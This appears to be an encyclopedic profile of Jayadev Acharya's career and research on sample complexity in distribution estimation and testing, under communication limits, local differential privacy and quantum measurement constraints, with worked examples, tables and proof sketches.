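# Jayadev Acharya: career and research in information theory and learning theory

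## Who is Jayadev Acharya, and what does he study?

Jayadev Acharya is an information theorist and learning theorist in the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Cornell University. Information theory is the mathematics of how compactly data can be stored and how reliably they can be sent. Learning theory is the study of what a procedure can infer from data and how much data it needs. In most of his papers, Acharya takes a simple statistical task, such as estimating the probabilities behind a stream of observations, and looks for the smallest number of observations needed. Since about 2018 he has mainly studied how that number grows when the statistician has limited access to the data, for example because each person may send only a few bits or must add noise for privacy. Acharya (2020) described his goal in these terms in a seminar talk, *Distributed Statistical Inference under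 Local Information Constraints*. He has since applied the same kind of analysis to quantum states, where copies of the state are the scarce resource, and to machine unlearning, where data that people withdraw must be removed from a trained model.

### Education and appointments

Acharya earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and electrical communication engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur in 2007. He then earned a master's degree (2009) and a doctorate (2014) at the University of California, San Diego, under Alon Orlitsky, an information theorist who works on estimating probabilities when the set of possible values is very large.

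Acharya won his first prize early in his doctorate. In 2010 he was one of five winners of the student paper award, now named after Jack Keil Wolf, at the IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory. The IEEE Information Theory Society counted more than 250 eligible papers and 44 finalists. The winning paper, *On reconstructing a string from its substring compositions* (2010), written with Hirakendu Das, Olgica Milenkovic, Orlitsky and Shengjun Pan, was motivated by protein sequencing. It studies whether a string can be recovered after many copies of it are broken into all its contiguous pieces, if one knows how many of each letter a piece contains but not their order. The paper almost completely determined the string lengths for which recovery is possible, and described families of strings that cannot be told apart from this information.

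The thesis, Acharya (2014), *Estimation and Compression Over Large Alphabets*, is about compression. A code that suits one source of data wastes bits on another. If the coder knows only that the source belongs to some class, the *redundancy* of the class is the number of bits beyond the theoretical minimum that the best single code uses on the worst source in the class. For n independent symbols drawn from k possible values, with n much larger than k, the redundancy is about ((k−1)/2)·log(n/k), which is negligible per symbol. When k is much larger than n, it is about n·log(k/n), and the redundancy per symbol does not approach zero. Real data often fall in this second regime, as when an article of a few hundred words draws on an English vocabulary of hundreds of thousands.

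One solution is to separate the structure of a sequence from its vocabulary. The *pattern* of a sequence replaces each symbol with a number that records the order of its first appearance, so "defendant" becomes 123241546. Earlier researchers had shown that the worst-case redundancy of patterns lies between roughly n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), whatever the size of the vocabulary. Acharya and his lab-mates showed that it is n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. In his thesis and again in later work, he draws a random number of samples, Poisson-distributed with mean n, instead of exactly n. This makes the counts of different symbols independent, which simplifies the calculations. He also used this technique to find the redundancy of sources whose probabilities fall off as a power law, a question that the researchers who posed it had left open.

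After his doctorate, Acharya was a postdoctoral researcher in MIT's Theory of Computation Group, hosted by Piotr Indyk. By fall 2016 he was on the Cornell faculty and teaching a topics course there, according to his homepage.

### Estimating a distribution and testing it

If a die has k faces with unknown probabilities, *distribution estimation* means rolling it n times and writing down approximate probabilities for all k faces. *Distribution testing* only requires deciding whether the die is fair or far from fair. Both tasks need a measure of distance, usually *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if a six-sided die lands on 1, 2 or 3 with total probability 0.6, split evenly, and on 4, 5 or 6 with total probability 0.4, also split evenly, its distance from a fair die is 0.1. The difference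 is largest for the event "three or less", which has probability 0.6 on this die and 0.5 on a fair one.

The *sample complexity* of a task is the smallest number of samples with which some method can do it to a stated accuracy α, with a success probability of, say, two thirds. Estimation to within α takes on the order of k/α² samples. For a k-sided die that is close to fair, the observed frequency of each face after n rolls is off by about 1/√(kn). These errors add up to about √(k/n) over all k faces, which falls below α once n reaches the order of k/α². No method improves on this order, because the k faces are roughly k separate unknowns, and each requires its own share of the rolls.

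Testing for uniformity takes only about √k/α² rolls. One can ignore which faces come up and count the pairs of rolls that match. Any two rolls match with probability 1/k if the die is fair, and with probability at least (1+4α²)/k if it is at distance α or more from fair. The difference is tiny, but n rolls contain about n²/2 pairs, so the expected surplus of matches is about 2n²α²/k. Chance fluctuations in the count for a fair die are only about n/√(2k), so the surplus exceeds them clearly when n is of order √k/α². As in the birthday paradox, repeats start to appear after about √k rolls, long before every face has come up once.

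With a million possible values and α = 0.1, the two formulas give a hundred million samples for estimation and a hundred thousand for testing, ignoring constants. Testing provides less information, because a "no" does not identify which values are too common. Both rates assume that the statistician sees every sample in full, and they are the baseline for Acharya's results on restricted data.

### Differential privacy

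The restriction that comes up most often in his work is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

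With δ = 0, changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor e^ε. A small ε means strong privacy, because an observer learns little about any one person's record from the output.

In this *central* form, someone has to hold the raw data and run M honestly. *Local* differential privacy removes that need by applying the guarantee to each person's message before it leaves their device. For any two values x and x′ that a person might hold, the probabilities of sending any given message must again be within a factor of e^ε of each other. The oldest example is randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. Any single answer is deniable (the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1), but the surveyor can still estimate the overall rate. If a fraction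 f of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + f/2. The local model is less accurate because everyone adds their own noise, whereas a trusted curator can add noise once, to the final average.

### Profile maximum likelihood

Many of the properties people want to know about a distribution, such as its entropy, the number of values it can produce and its distance from uniform, stay the same if one relabels its values. Such properties are called *symmetric*. The only useful information a sample gives about them is its *profile*, meaning how many values appeared once, how many twice, and so on. In the thesis's example, GOOD and TODO have the same profile because each has two letters that occur once and one that occurs twice.

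Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate a distribution, by choosing the one that makes the observed data most probable. *Compressed Maximum Likelihood*, a later paper from San Diego, uses the stock example of a coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses, which gives an estimate of 0.6 for the probability of heads. *Profile* maximum likelihood applies the same method to the profile alone and can give quite different answers. Suppose three draws come out A, A, B. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. The profile records only that one value came up twice and another once. A fair coin makes that profile most probable, producing it three times in four.

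Orlitsky and others proposed profile maximum likelihood in 2004. Acharya's work on it runs from a 2009 conference paper on short and special patterns, with Orlitsky and Pan, to *A Unified Maximum Likelihood Approach for Estimating Symmetric Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2017), with Das, Orlitsky and Ananda Theertha Suresh. By then, researchers had designed a separate sample-optimal estimator for each of several properties. The 2017 paper showed that a single method, which finds the profile maximum likelihood distribution and computes the desired property from it, works for all of them.

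The proof starts with a specialized estimator that uses the profile and, for every distribution, lands within α of the right answer except with probability β. If a profile has probability greater than β under the true distribution, the estimator must be within α of the right answer on that profile, or it would fail too often. The profile maximum likelihood distribution gives the same profile at least as much probability, so the same estimate must also be within α of the right answer for that distribution. The two answers are therefore within 2α of each other. The remaining profiles each have probability at most β. The profiles of n samples correspond one to one with the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, and there are fewer than e^(3√n) of those, so the remaining profiles together have probability at most β·e^(3√n). Good estimators can make β small enough for this total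 to be negligible, because no single sample changes their estimates much.

The theorem does not cover extremely fine accuracy, where β cannot be made small enough, and it does not give a way to find the maximizing distribution, which is hard to compute. But an approximate maximizer is enough for the argument, and Moses Charikar, Kirankumar Shiragur and Aaron Sidford gave an efficient way to compute one in 2019.

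### Optimal testing for properties of distributions

Uniformity is the simplest property to test. Often the hypothesis is that a distribution belongs to a class, such as those whose probabilities never increase from one value to the next, or those whose probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015), which Acharya wrote with Constantinos Daskalakis and Gautam Kamath at MIT, gave testers for several such classes that need only about √k/α² samples when k is large, and proved that no tester can use fewer, up to constant factors. The NIPS conference selected it for a spotlight presentation, which 4.5% of submissions received.

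The natural plan is to fit a member q of the class to the data, then test whether the true distribution p matches q. A fit is never exact, so the test has to accept distributions that are merely close to q. If closeness is measured in total variation distance, this tolerance raises the number of samples needed from √k to nearly k. Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath avoided this increase by using a stricter measure, the chi-square distance, which is the sum of (pᵢ−qᵢ)²/qᵢ over all values i. Their tester accepts when p is close to q in chi-square distance and rejects when p is far from q in total variation, and the number of samples needed stays at √k/α². Its statistic uses the Poisson device from the thesis. If Nᵢ is the number of times value i appears, the sum of ((Nᵢ−nqᵢ)²−Nᵢ)/(nqᵢ) has an average of exactly n times the chi-square distance. Each class also needs a fitting procedure that is accurate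 enough in chi-square distance. The structure of the classes in the paper makes this possible with few samples.

### Collaborators and students

Suresh, another of Orlitsky's doctoral students, co-wrote a dozen of the papers listed on Acharya's homepage in 2016. He is now a research scientist at Google, according to Google Research's page *Ananda Theertha Suresh*. Kamath was a doctoral student of Daskalakis when they wrote the testing paper. He went on to the University of Waterloo and in 2026 joined New York University's Courant Institute, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *NYU Courant inducts Indian American computer science scholars*.

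Acharya's main collaborators on restricted data are Clément Canonne and Himanshu Tyagi. Their work on it began in earnest with Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi (2018), *Inference under Information Constraints I*. Canonne had already published a 2015 paper with Acharya and Kamath on testers that may restrict their sampling to a subset of their choosing. Tyagi had worked with Acharya, Orlitsky and Suresh on estimating Rényi entropy, a generalization of the usual entropy, around the time of a postdoctoral stay in San Diego. Canonne is a senior lecturer at the University of Sydney, according to the university's page *Dr Clement Canonne*. Tyagi moved to the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru in 2015 and is a professor there. He also co-founded Sentient, an AI start-up whose value Abrar put at $1.2 billion in *Sentient cofounder calls for viable and decentralised open-source AI*.

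Two of Acharya's doctoral students, Ziteng Sun and Yuhan Liu, joined the same project, and all five researchers wrote *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints* together (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2020). Sun is now a research scientist at Google. Liu finished at Cornell in 2024, later applied the methods to quantum physics, and gave the talk *Learning with classical and quantum information constraints* (Liu, 2026) as a postdoctoral researcher at Rice University. Ayush Sekhari, who was first author on the 2021 unlearning paper with Acharya, Kamath and Suresh, earned his doctorate in Cornell's computer science department. After a postdoctoral position at MIT, he joined the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, where he applies reinforcement learning to protein engineering.

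### Grants and tutorials

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave Acharya a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth $552,654 over five years. The foundation wanted the project, titled "Statistical Inference Under Information Constraints: Efficient Algorithms and Fundamental Limits", to bring together researchers from computer science, information theory, machine learning and statistics. Acharya explained the idea with the example of a phone app, which should "communicate as little as possible, leak little information about the user", be small and use little power, according to the News India Times article *Indian American professor receives award from National Science Foundation*. He argued that data science needs to know how far such resources can be traded against one another.

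He has also held two smaller grants from the foundation, one for researchers starting out in computing and one in communications and information, and a Google Faculty Research Award. The profile *Jayadev Acharya* at AIFS, an institute for AI in food systems, lists these awards and links him to several food safety projects.

By 2020, work on restricted data had produced enough shared techniques to teach. That year Acharya gave a tutorial at FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science. He gave a second with Canonne and Tyagi at the learning theory conference COLT in August 2021, with Sun as one of the recitation tutors. The COLT tutorial concentrated on lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can succeed with fewer than a certain number of samples. In *COLT 2021 Tutorial*, Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi (2021) promised "plug-and-play" recipes that the audience could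 apply to their own problems.

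## How much more data is needed when each person may reveal only a little?

Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi, with several co-authors, worked out how much more data estimation and testing need under limits on what each person reveals, in three papers titled "Inference under Information Constraints". In their model, n users each hold one sample from an unknown distribution over k values. Each user sends one message to a server, which estimates or tests the distribution. A *channel* is the random rule that turns a user's value into a message, and the limit on information determines which channels the users may choose. Under a communication limit, they may choose any channel whose messages are at most ℓ bits long. Under local differential privacy, they may choose any channel in which changing the user's value changes the probability of each message by a factor of at most e^ε.

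All users send their messages at the same time, without seeing anyone else's. In the first paper, Acharya and colleagues distinguish two kinds of plan that users can agree on beforehand. With *private coins*, each user chooses a channel using random bits that nobody else sees. With *shared randomness*, all users and the server see the same random bits, for instance from a random seed that the server broadcasts. Users still need private noise with shared randomness, because otherwise the server could use the shared bits to undo the protection. Each user holds one sample, so the sample complexity is also the number of users needed.

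### Hadamard Response

For locally private estimation, the methods available in early 2018 required either too many samples or long messages. The direct extension of randomized response sends the user's true value with a probability e^ε times that of any other value. Its messages are short, but with k = 1,024 possible values and ε = 1, a user reports the truth only about 0.27% of the time, and the method needs about k³/(α²ε²) samples. RAPPOR, a scheme from Google, writes the value as a string of k bits with a single 1 and flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2)+1). This reduces the number of samples to k²/(α²ε²), the best possible order when ε is small. However, the string is mostly noise and compresses poorly, so each user has to send on the order of k bits.

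In *Hadamard Response* (2018), Acharya, Sun and Zhang combined short messages with the smaller number of samples. Their scheme uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. One can build such a matrix by starting with a single +1 and repeatedly arranging four copies of the current table in a square, with all signs reversed in the bottom right copy. The scheme takes the smallest such table with more than k rows, skips the first row, which contains only +1s, and assigns each value its own row from the rest. For three values, A, B and C, the rows are as follows.

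| Value | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each user sends the number of one column. With probability e^ε/(e^ε+1), the user picks the column at random from those with a +1 in the row for their value, and otherwise from those with a −1. If e^ε = 3, a user whose value is A sends 1 or 3 with probability 3/8 each, and 2 or 4 with probability 1/8 each. No message is more than three times as likely under one value as under another, so the scheme satisfies the privacy condition.

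To estimate the probability of A, the server computes the share of messages that are 1 or 3. Users who hold A send one of these three quarters of the time. Users who hold B or C do so exactly half the time, because their rows agree with A's in half of the columns. The expected share is therefore 1/2 + p(A)/4, so the server subtracts 1/2 from the observed share and multiplies by 4. For general ε the multiplier is 2(e^ε+1)/(e^ε−1). Doing this for every value amounts to multiplying the list of column frequencies by the matrix, which a standard algorithm, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, does in about k·log k steps.

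Privacy requires more data because the decoding rule magnifies random error. Each share is close to one half, so it fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), and for small ε the server multiplies this error by about 4/ε. Over k values, the errors add up to the order of k/(ε√n). This total falls below α once n reaches the order of k²/(α²ε²). Without privacy, the error for each value is only about 1/√(kn), as in the earlier example of the die.

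For k = 1,024 and ε = 1, a Hadamard Response message has 11 bits, while a RAPPOR message has on the order of a thousand. The server's running time grows as n + k for Hadamard Response, up to logarithmic factors, and as n·k for RAPPOR. Acharya and colleagues simulated the schemes with up to 10,000 values and a million users. At k = 10,000, Hadamard Response decoded the data about 100 times faster than RAPPOR or subset selection, in which each user sends a random set of values. Subset selection had the smallest errors in their plots, and those of Hadamard Response were slightly larger. For weaker privacy, they replaced the matrix with one made of smaller Hadamard blocks, which keeps the number of samples optimal for every ε. RAPPOR needs more samples than the optimum at intermediate levels of privacy.

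### One bit per user

A year later, Acharya and Sun (2019), in *Communication Complexity in Locally Private Distribution Estimation and Heavy Hitters*, reduced the message to a single bit. They assign each user a column of the matrix in advance. The +1s in that column mark a set of values, and the user reports whether their own value is in the set, giving the wrong answer with probability 1/(e^ε+1). The server estimates the probability of each set from the users who share its column, then uses the same matrix to convert these estimates into probabilities of single values. The scheme needs no shared randomness, and the number of samples is still of order k²/(α²ε²).

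It works only because different users follow different rules. If everyone followed the same rule, with fewer than k possible messages, the message probabilities would give fewer equations than unknowns. Some pair of distributions with no value in common would then produce each message with the same probability, and no number of users would be enough to tell them apart. A scheme with one rule for everybody therefore needs messages of about log₂ k bits, which Hadamard Response achieves to within two bits.

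Acharya and Sun also showed that, without shared randomness, one bit per user is too little for a related task called *heavy hitter* estimation. Here the server estimates how often each value occurs among the actual users, who need not be a random sample. Splitting them into fixed groups is risky because one group may differ systematically from the rest. They proved that an optimal method without shared randomness needs messages whose length grows with the smaller of log k and log n. One bit is enough when randomness is shared.

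### The sample complexities

The table gives the number of users needed, ignoring constant factors. The formulas hold for ℓ up to log₂ k and ε up to 1.

| Task | No limit | Messages of ℓ bits | ε-local privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, with or without shared randomness | k/α² | k²/(α²·2^ℓ) | k²/(α²ε²) |
| Testing with shared randomness | √k/α² | k/(α²·2^(ℓ/2)) | k/(α²ε²) |
| Testing with private coins | √k/α² | k^(3/2)/(α²·2^ℓ) | k^(3/2)/(α²ε²) |

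For k = 1,024, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, testing needs about 3,200 samples with full access to the data, 102,400 under local privacy with shared randomness, and 3.3 million under local privacy without it. Estimation needs about 102,400 samples with full access and 105 million under local privacy. If each user sends one bit and there is no privacy requirement, the numbers are roughly similar to those for privacy at ε = 1: about 72,000 samples for testing with shared randomness, 1.6 million for testing without it, and 52 million for estimation. With ten bits, a user can send the whole value, so the communication formulas give the same figures as full access.

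Constant factors can change these figures considerably. In this example, the error bound for Hadamard Response guarantees an average total variation distance of at most 0.1 with about 490 million users, nearly five times the 105 million from the formula.

Other researchers had already found the estimation rates, but the testing rates and the gap between private coins and shared randomness were new. The first paper supplied the lower bounds, and the other two gave methods that match them. For short messages, Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi (2020) proposed "simulate-and-infer" in *Inference Under Information Constraints II*. The server combines messages from about k/2^ℓ users into one sample from the unknown distribution, then applies an ordinary method to the simulated samples. Needing that many users per sample accounts for the extra factor in the table for estimation and for testing with private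 coins.

For local privacy, *Inference under Information Constraints III* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for data that an organization has already collected with RAPPOR. The test needs k^(3/2)/(α²ε²) users, which is optimal without shared randomness. A test that directly extends randomized response needs k times as many. A one-bit version based on Hadamard Response has the same sample complexity as the RAPPOR test. The paper also covers independence testing, where each person has two attributes with k possible values each and the server tests whether the attributes are related. This takes about k³/(α²ε²) users without shared randomness and k²/(α²ε²) with it.

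### Why shared randomness helps testing

In the best locally private test for uniformity, the shared bits select a random half of the k values, and each user gives a noisy yes-or-no answer about whether their value is in it. Under the uniform distribution, the half has probability 1/2. If the distribution is at distance α from uniform, some values in the half are too common and others too rare. These deviations partly cancel, as in a random walk, and the half's probability typically differs from 1/2 by at least about α/√k. The noise in the answers multiplies this difference by about ε/2. Detecting a bias of size b in a coin takes about 1/b² tosses, so the server needs about k/(α²ε²) answers. Some halves hide the deviation, so the server repeats the test with a few other random halves.

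The general version of this technique is called *domain compression*. Randomly merging k values into k′ groups shrinks the distance between two distributions by a factor of at most about √(k/k′), with a probability that does not depend on k. *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2023) uses this result to turn tests with private randomness into tests with shared randomness.

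Without shared bits, the users would have to fix the half in advance. A distribution far from uniform could then still pass, for example if some values in the half were too common and others in it were too rare by the same total amount. The users have to spread their answers over many sets to rule this out, so each set receives fewer answers.

Even a few shared random bits reduce the number of users needed. In 2020, Acharya, Canonne, Yanjun Han, Sun and Tyagi found the exact tradeoff for ℓ-bit messages. With s shared bits, the number of users is (√k/α²) × √(k/2^ℓ) × √(k/2^(ℓ+s)), where each of the last two factors is replaced by 1 if it is below 1. One extra bit per message therefore saves as many users as two extra shared bits. For one-bit messages and k = 1,024, nine shared bits give the full benefit.

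### Chi-square contraction

To prove that no method can do better, Acharya and colleagues start from the uniform distribution and group the k values into pairs. In each pair they raise the probability of one value to (1+2α)/k and lower that of the other to (1−2α)/k. With 1,024 values there are 512 pairs and two choices for each, which gives 2^512 distributions, all at distance α from uniform. Estimating the distribution accurately requires identifying which value was raised in most pairs, and testing for uniformity requires telling a randomly chosen member of this family from the uniform distribution.

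Each of these distributions has a chi-square distance of 4α² from uniform. Passing the samples through the channel brings the distributions closer together, and this loss of distance is the *contraction* in the first paper's title. To measure it, the paper defines a matrix H(W) for each channel W, with one row and one column per pair. Let dᵢ(y) be the difference between the probabilities of message y under the two values of pair i, and let t(y) be the sum of its probabilities under all k values. The entry for pairs i and j is the sum of dᵢ(y)·dⱼ(y)/t(y) over all messages y. If a channel treats the two values of a pair alike, its messages don't help distinguish them, and every entry in that pair's row and column is zero.

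The average chi-square distance between message distributions is exactly 4α²/k times the trace of H(W), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace equals k if users send their samples in full. It is at most 2^ℓ for ℓ-bit messages and of order ε² under local privacy. With k = 1,024, a one-bit message therefore preserves at most 1/512 of the distance. An estimator needs information of order k to get most of the pairs right, and each message contributes at most about (4α²/k)·2^ℓ. It therefore needs at least k²/(α²·2^ℓ) users, up to constants. Replacing 2^ℓ with ε² gives the rate for privacy. Shared randomness cannot lower these numbers, because the limit on the trace applies to every channel, however users coordinate their choices.

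Testing requires a finer calculation, because a test does not need to recover the individual choices. The paper compares the uniform distribution with the average of the whole family over n samples, which is much closer to uniform than a typical member is. It bounds this distance by drawing two members of the family at random and measuring how much their deviations from uniform overlap. The deviations usually agree on about half of the pairs, so most of the overlap cancels. With shared randomness, the resulting bound is k/α² divided by the Frobenius norm of H(W), the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is at most of order 2^(ℓ/2) for short messages and ε² for privacy, which gives the rates in the table.

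With private coins, the family of distributions can depend on the channels. H(W) describes how strongly a message responds to each pattern of deviations across the pairs, and its trace limits the total response over k/2 independent patterns. Once the users' channels are fixed, the messages must respond no more strongly than average to many patterns. A distribution whose deviations follow one of those patterns is hard to detect, which raises the bound to k^(3/2)/α² divided by the trace. Shared randomness prevents this because the distribution cannot be tailored to channels the users have not yet drawn. In estimation, the server has to learn the deviations in all the patterns, so there are none to exploit or avoid.

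### What interaction adds

The results so far assume that no user sees anyone else's message. If users report one after another, later users can adapt their channels to earlier messages. In *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints*, Acharya and colleagues proved that this does not improve any estimation rate in the table, and that in testing it gives no improvement over shared randomness.

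Several research groups had already published parts of this result, but the authors found gaps in most of the proofs. John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright's argument for private estimation treated each new sample as independent of earlier messages, which in their setting holds only if users do not react to one another. Two papers on communication limits by Yanjun Han, Ayfer Özgür, Tsachy Weissman and co-authors relied on a reduction to the non-interactive case that is not valid in general. Han, Özgür and Weissman later repaired their proofs with the new techniques. Kareem Amin, Matthew Joseph and Jieming Mao also fixed a flaw in the conference version of their bound for private testing. Thomas Berrett and Cristina Butucea had independently proved the same testing bound, and the authors reported no gap in that proof.

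Adaptive messages are hard to analyze because they become correlated in complicated ways. The new proof bounds what the messages reveal about each pair separately, assuming the choices for all the other pairs are known, instead of what they reveal about all pairs jointly. It then adds up the contributions one message at a time. For some types of limit, the resulting bound for testing is lower than the non-interactive one by a factor of up to k^(1/4), so interaction might help in those cases.

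Acharya and his coauthors constructed a "leaky query" model in which interaction does help. Each user's exact value leaks to the server with probability 1/√k, and otherwise the server learns only whether the value belongs to a set of the user's choice. Without interaction, testing for uniformity takes about k/α² users. With interaction, the server can collect leaked values from the first users, and later users can report whether their own value is in that collection. If the distribution is far from uniform, common values leak more often, so the collection has a higher total probability than it would under a uniform distribution. Testing for this difference takes only about k^(3/4)/α² users.

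The proof of the saving covers only α of at least roughly 8/k^(1/8). Because total variation distance cannot exceed 1, the number of possible values, k, must be at least in the tens of millions. The authors expect a more elaborate protocol to handle smaller α.

### Dishonest users and other extensions

The model assumes that users follow the protocol, and private protocols are sensitive to users who don't. In Hadamard Response, the server multiplies small surpluses by a large factor, which also amplifies false messages. Suppose that k = 1,024, ε = 1, the distribution is uniform, and one user in 11,000 is fake. If all the fake users send the same column number, then under the plain decoding rule they raise the estimates for about half of the values, lower the others, and can move the result by a total variation distance of 0.1. Adding more users does not reduce this error if the proportion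 of fake ones stays the same.

*Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (2021) applies the lower-bound method to this problem by finding how many messages an attacker would have to change to make data from the perturbed family look like data from the uniform distribution. If the attacker controls that many users, no server can tell the two apart. The bounds again depend on H(W), so channels that reveal less about the data also make an attack easier.

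Assuming one sample per user is another restriction, since a phone or a hospital usually holds many records. User-level privacy is the stronger requirement that all of a person's samples be protected together. *Optimal Private and Communication Constraint Distributed Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2024) studies testing when each server holds many observations, by comparing the problem with one about Gaussian data. It covers protocols with and without shared randomness, but not interactive ones.

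*Unified lower bounds for interactive high-dimensional estimation under information constraints* (2020) extends the interactive estimation bounds from discrete distributions to Gaussian data and lists of independent yes-or-no attributes, under several measures of error. *Simpler Distribution Testing with Little Memory* (2023) uses domain compression when the tester's memory is limited. *Distributed Gaussian Mean Testing under Communication Constraints* (2026) considers users who hold high-dimensional Gaussian samples and share only a few random bits. Its compression method resembles domain compression, and many fewer users are again needed for each additional shared bit, but one message bit is no longer equivalent to two shared bits.

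## How many copies of a quantum state are needed when only simple measurements are possible?

Since 2024, Acharya and Liu have applied the methods they developed for private and compressed data to quantum physics. A measurement reveals only part of the information in a quantum system, much as a short or noisy message reveals only part of a user's data.

A *qubit* is the smallest unit of quantum information, for example the spin of an electron. The *state* of a group of qubits determines the probability of every outcome of every possible measurement on them. The state of N qubits is a matrix with 2^N rows and columns, and specifying it takes 4^N − 1 independent numbers. A *measurement* gives a random outcome and disturbs the qubits, so an experimenter has to prepare a state many times to learn about it. The *copy complexity* of a task is the number of identically prepared copies it requires.

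In a *Pauli measurement*, each qubit is measured separately in one of three ways, X, Y or Z. For an electron's spin, these correspond to three perpendicular directions. With three choices per qubit, N qubits have 3^N possible settings. Each qubit gives +1 or −1, so each setting produces a string of N signs.

*Tomography*, the quantum counterpart of distribution estimation, means estimating the whole state. *Mixedness testing*, the counterpart of uniformity testing, means deciding whether the state is *maximally mixed* or at distance α or more from the maximally mixed state. Every Pauli measurement of the maximally mixed state produces a completely random string. *State certification* generalizes mixedness testing by comparing the unknown state with any known target, for instance to check that a device produces the intended state. The distance between two states is the largest total variation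 distance between their outcome distributions under any measurement. The papers use twice this value, which changes only constant factors.

### The price of simple measurements

The most powerful measurements act on all copies jointly, which requires a quantum memory large enough to keep every copy intact until the measurement. Measuring one copy at a time removes that requirement, but the best such measurements still act on all N qubits of a copy together and use many multi-qubit gates. Pauli measurements don't need these gates, which are prone to error on current hardware.

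The table gives the copy complexity for each kind of measurement, leaving out constants and the factor 1/α². The last row also leaves out factors that grow only as a power of N. The figures in brackets are for ten qubits.

| Measurements | Tomography | Testing, random settings | Testing, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies jointly | 4^N (1 million) | 2^N (1,000) | 2^N (1,000) |
| One copy at a time | 8^N (1.1 billion) | (√8)^N (33,000) | 4^N (1 million) |
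| One qubit at a time | 10^N (10 billion) | (√10)^N (100,000) | (√27)^N to (√30)^N (14 to 24 million) |

Other researchers established most of the results in the first two rows. Acharya and Liu proved that fixed settings need 4^N copies when the experimenter measures one copy at a time. The last row comes largely from their work with Abhilash Dharmavarapu of Cornell and Nengkun Yu of Stony Brook University. In that row, the range for fixed settings applies to Pauli measurements.

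### Where the 10 comes from

A *Pauli observable* of *weight* w is the product of the outcomes of measuring w of the N qubits, with X, Y or Z chosen separately for each. Its average over many copies shows how strongly those outcomes are correlated, and the averages of all 4^N − 1 observables together determine the state.

There are C(N,w) ways to choose the qubits and 3^w ways to choose their directions, so there are C(N,w)·3^w observables of weight w. Each is visible only in settings that match it on all w qubits, which is a share 3^(−w) of the settings. If the experimenter divides n copies evenly among the settings, n/3^w of them provide information about a given observable, and the squared error of its estimated average is at most 3^w/n. Adding this up over all observables gives

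(1/n) · Σ C(N,w)·3^w·3^w = (1/n) · Σ C(N,w)·9^w = 10^N/n.

The last step applies the binomial theorem to (1+9)^N. The squared error of the estimated state is at most this total, so 10^N/α² copies are enough. With two qubits, for example, the six observables of weight 1 contribute 3/n each, and the nine of weight 2 contribute 9/n each. These add up to 99/n, and the formula's term for w = 0 brings the total to 100/n.

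In *Pauli measurements are not optimal for single-copy tomography* (2025), Acharya, Liu and colleagues presented this analysis as an improvement on an earlier bound of about 12^N. In their next paper, they also credit the 10^N bound to a 2020 paper by Yu and a 2024 paper by Carlos de Gois and Matthias Kleinmann. The first paper's main advance was a lower bound of 9.118^N/α², which proved that Pauli measurements are worse than the best measurements on one copy at a time, as experiments had already suggested.

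The proof starts from the maximally mixed state and shifts the averages of many observables slightly up or down at random, like the paired shifts in the classical proofs. The first paper shifted the averages of about half of all observables, those with the largest weights. A few months later, *Pauli Measurements Are Near-Optimal for Single-Qubit Tomography* (Acharya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only the observables that involve at least nine tenths of the qubits. For large N, these are a tiny fraction of all observables but account for about half of the sum above. Shifting only these raised the lower bound to 10^N/(√N·α²), which for ten qubits is within a factor of about three of the upper bound, apart from constants.

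The new bound covers *adaptive* schemes, in which earlier outcomes influence later settings, and every measurement that treats qubits separately. Measuring a spin along a direction between X and Z, for instance, does not help, because the squares of a measurement's sensitivities to X, Y and Z add up to at most 1. Gaining information about one direction therefore means losing information about the others.

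### Random and fixed measurements

For testing, it matters whether the experimenter chooses the measurements at random. Suppose the experimenter always measures every qubit in the Z direction. The maximally mixed state gives a uniformly random string of signs, but so does a state in which every qubit points along X. These two states are almost as far apart as possible, yet no number of Z measurements can distinguish them. Measuring every qubit once in the X direction usually would, because the second state always gives +1 on every qubit.

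Any fixed list of measurements has weak spots of this kind, though usually less extreme ones. Shared randomness avoids them, as it does in classical testing. In *The role of shared randomness in quantum state certification with unentangled measurements*, Liu and Acharya (2024) proved that when copies are measured one at a time, certification takes (√8)^N/α² copies with random measurements and 4^N/α² with fixed ones, which is √(2^N) times as many. Yu had already found a fixed scheme that needs only 4^N/α² copies, but nobody had shown that fixed schemes couldn't do better.

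The figure for random measurements follows from the classical uniformity test. A random measurement on all N qubits has 2^N outcomes. If the state is at distance α from the maximally mixed state, their outcome distributions are typically about α/√(2^N) apart. Substituting k = 2^N and this smaller distance into the classical rate of √k/α² gives √(2^N)·2^N/α², or (√8)^N/α². The experimenter has to use the same random measurement on many copies, because choosing one independently for each copy, the equivalent of private coins, is no better than using a fixed list of measurements.

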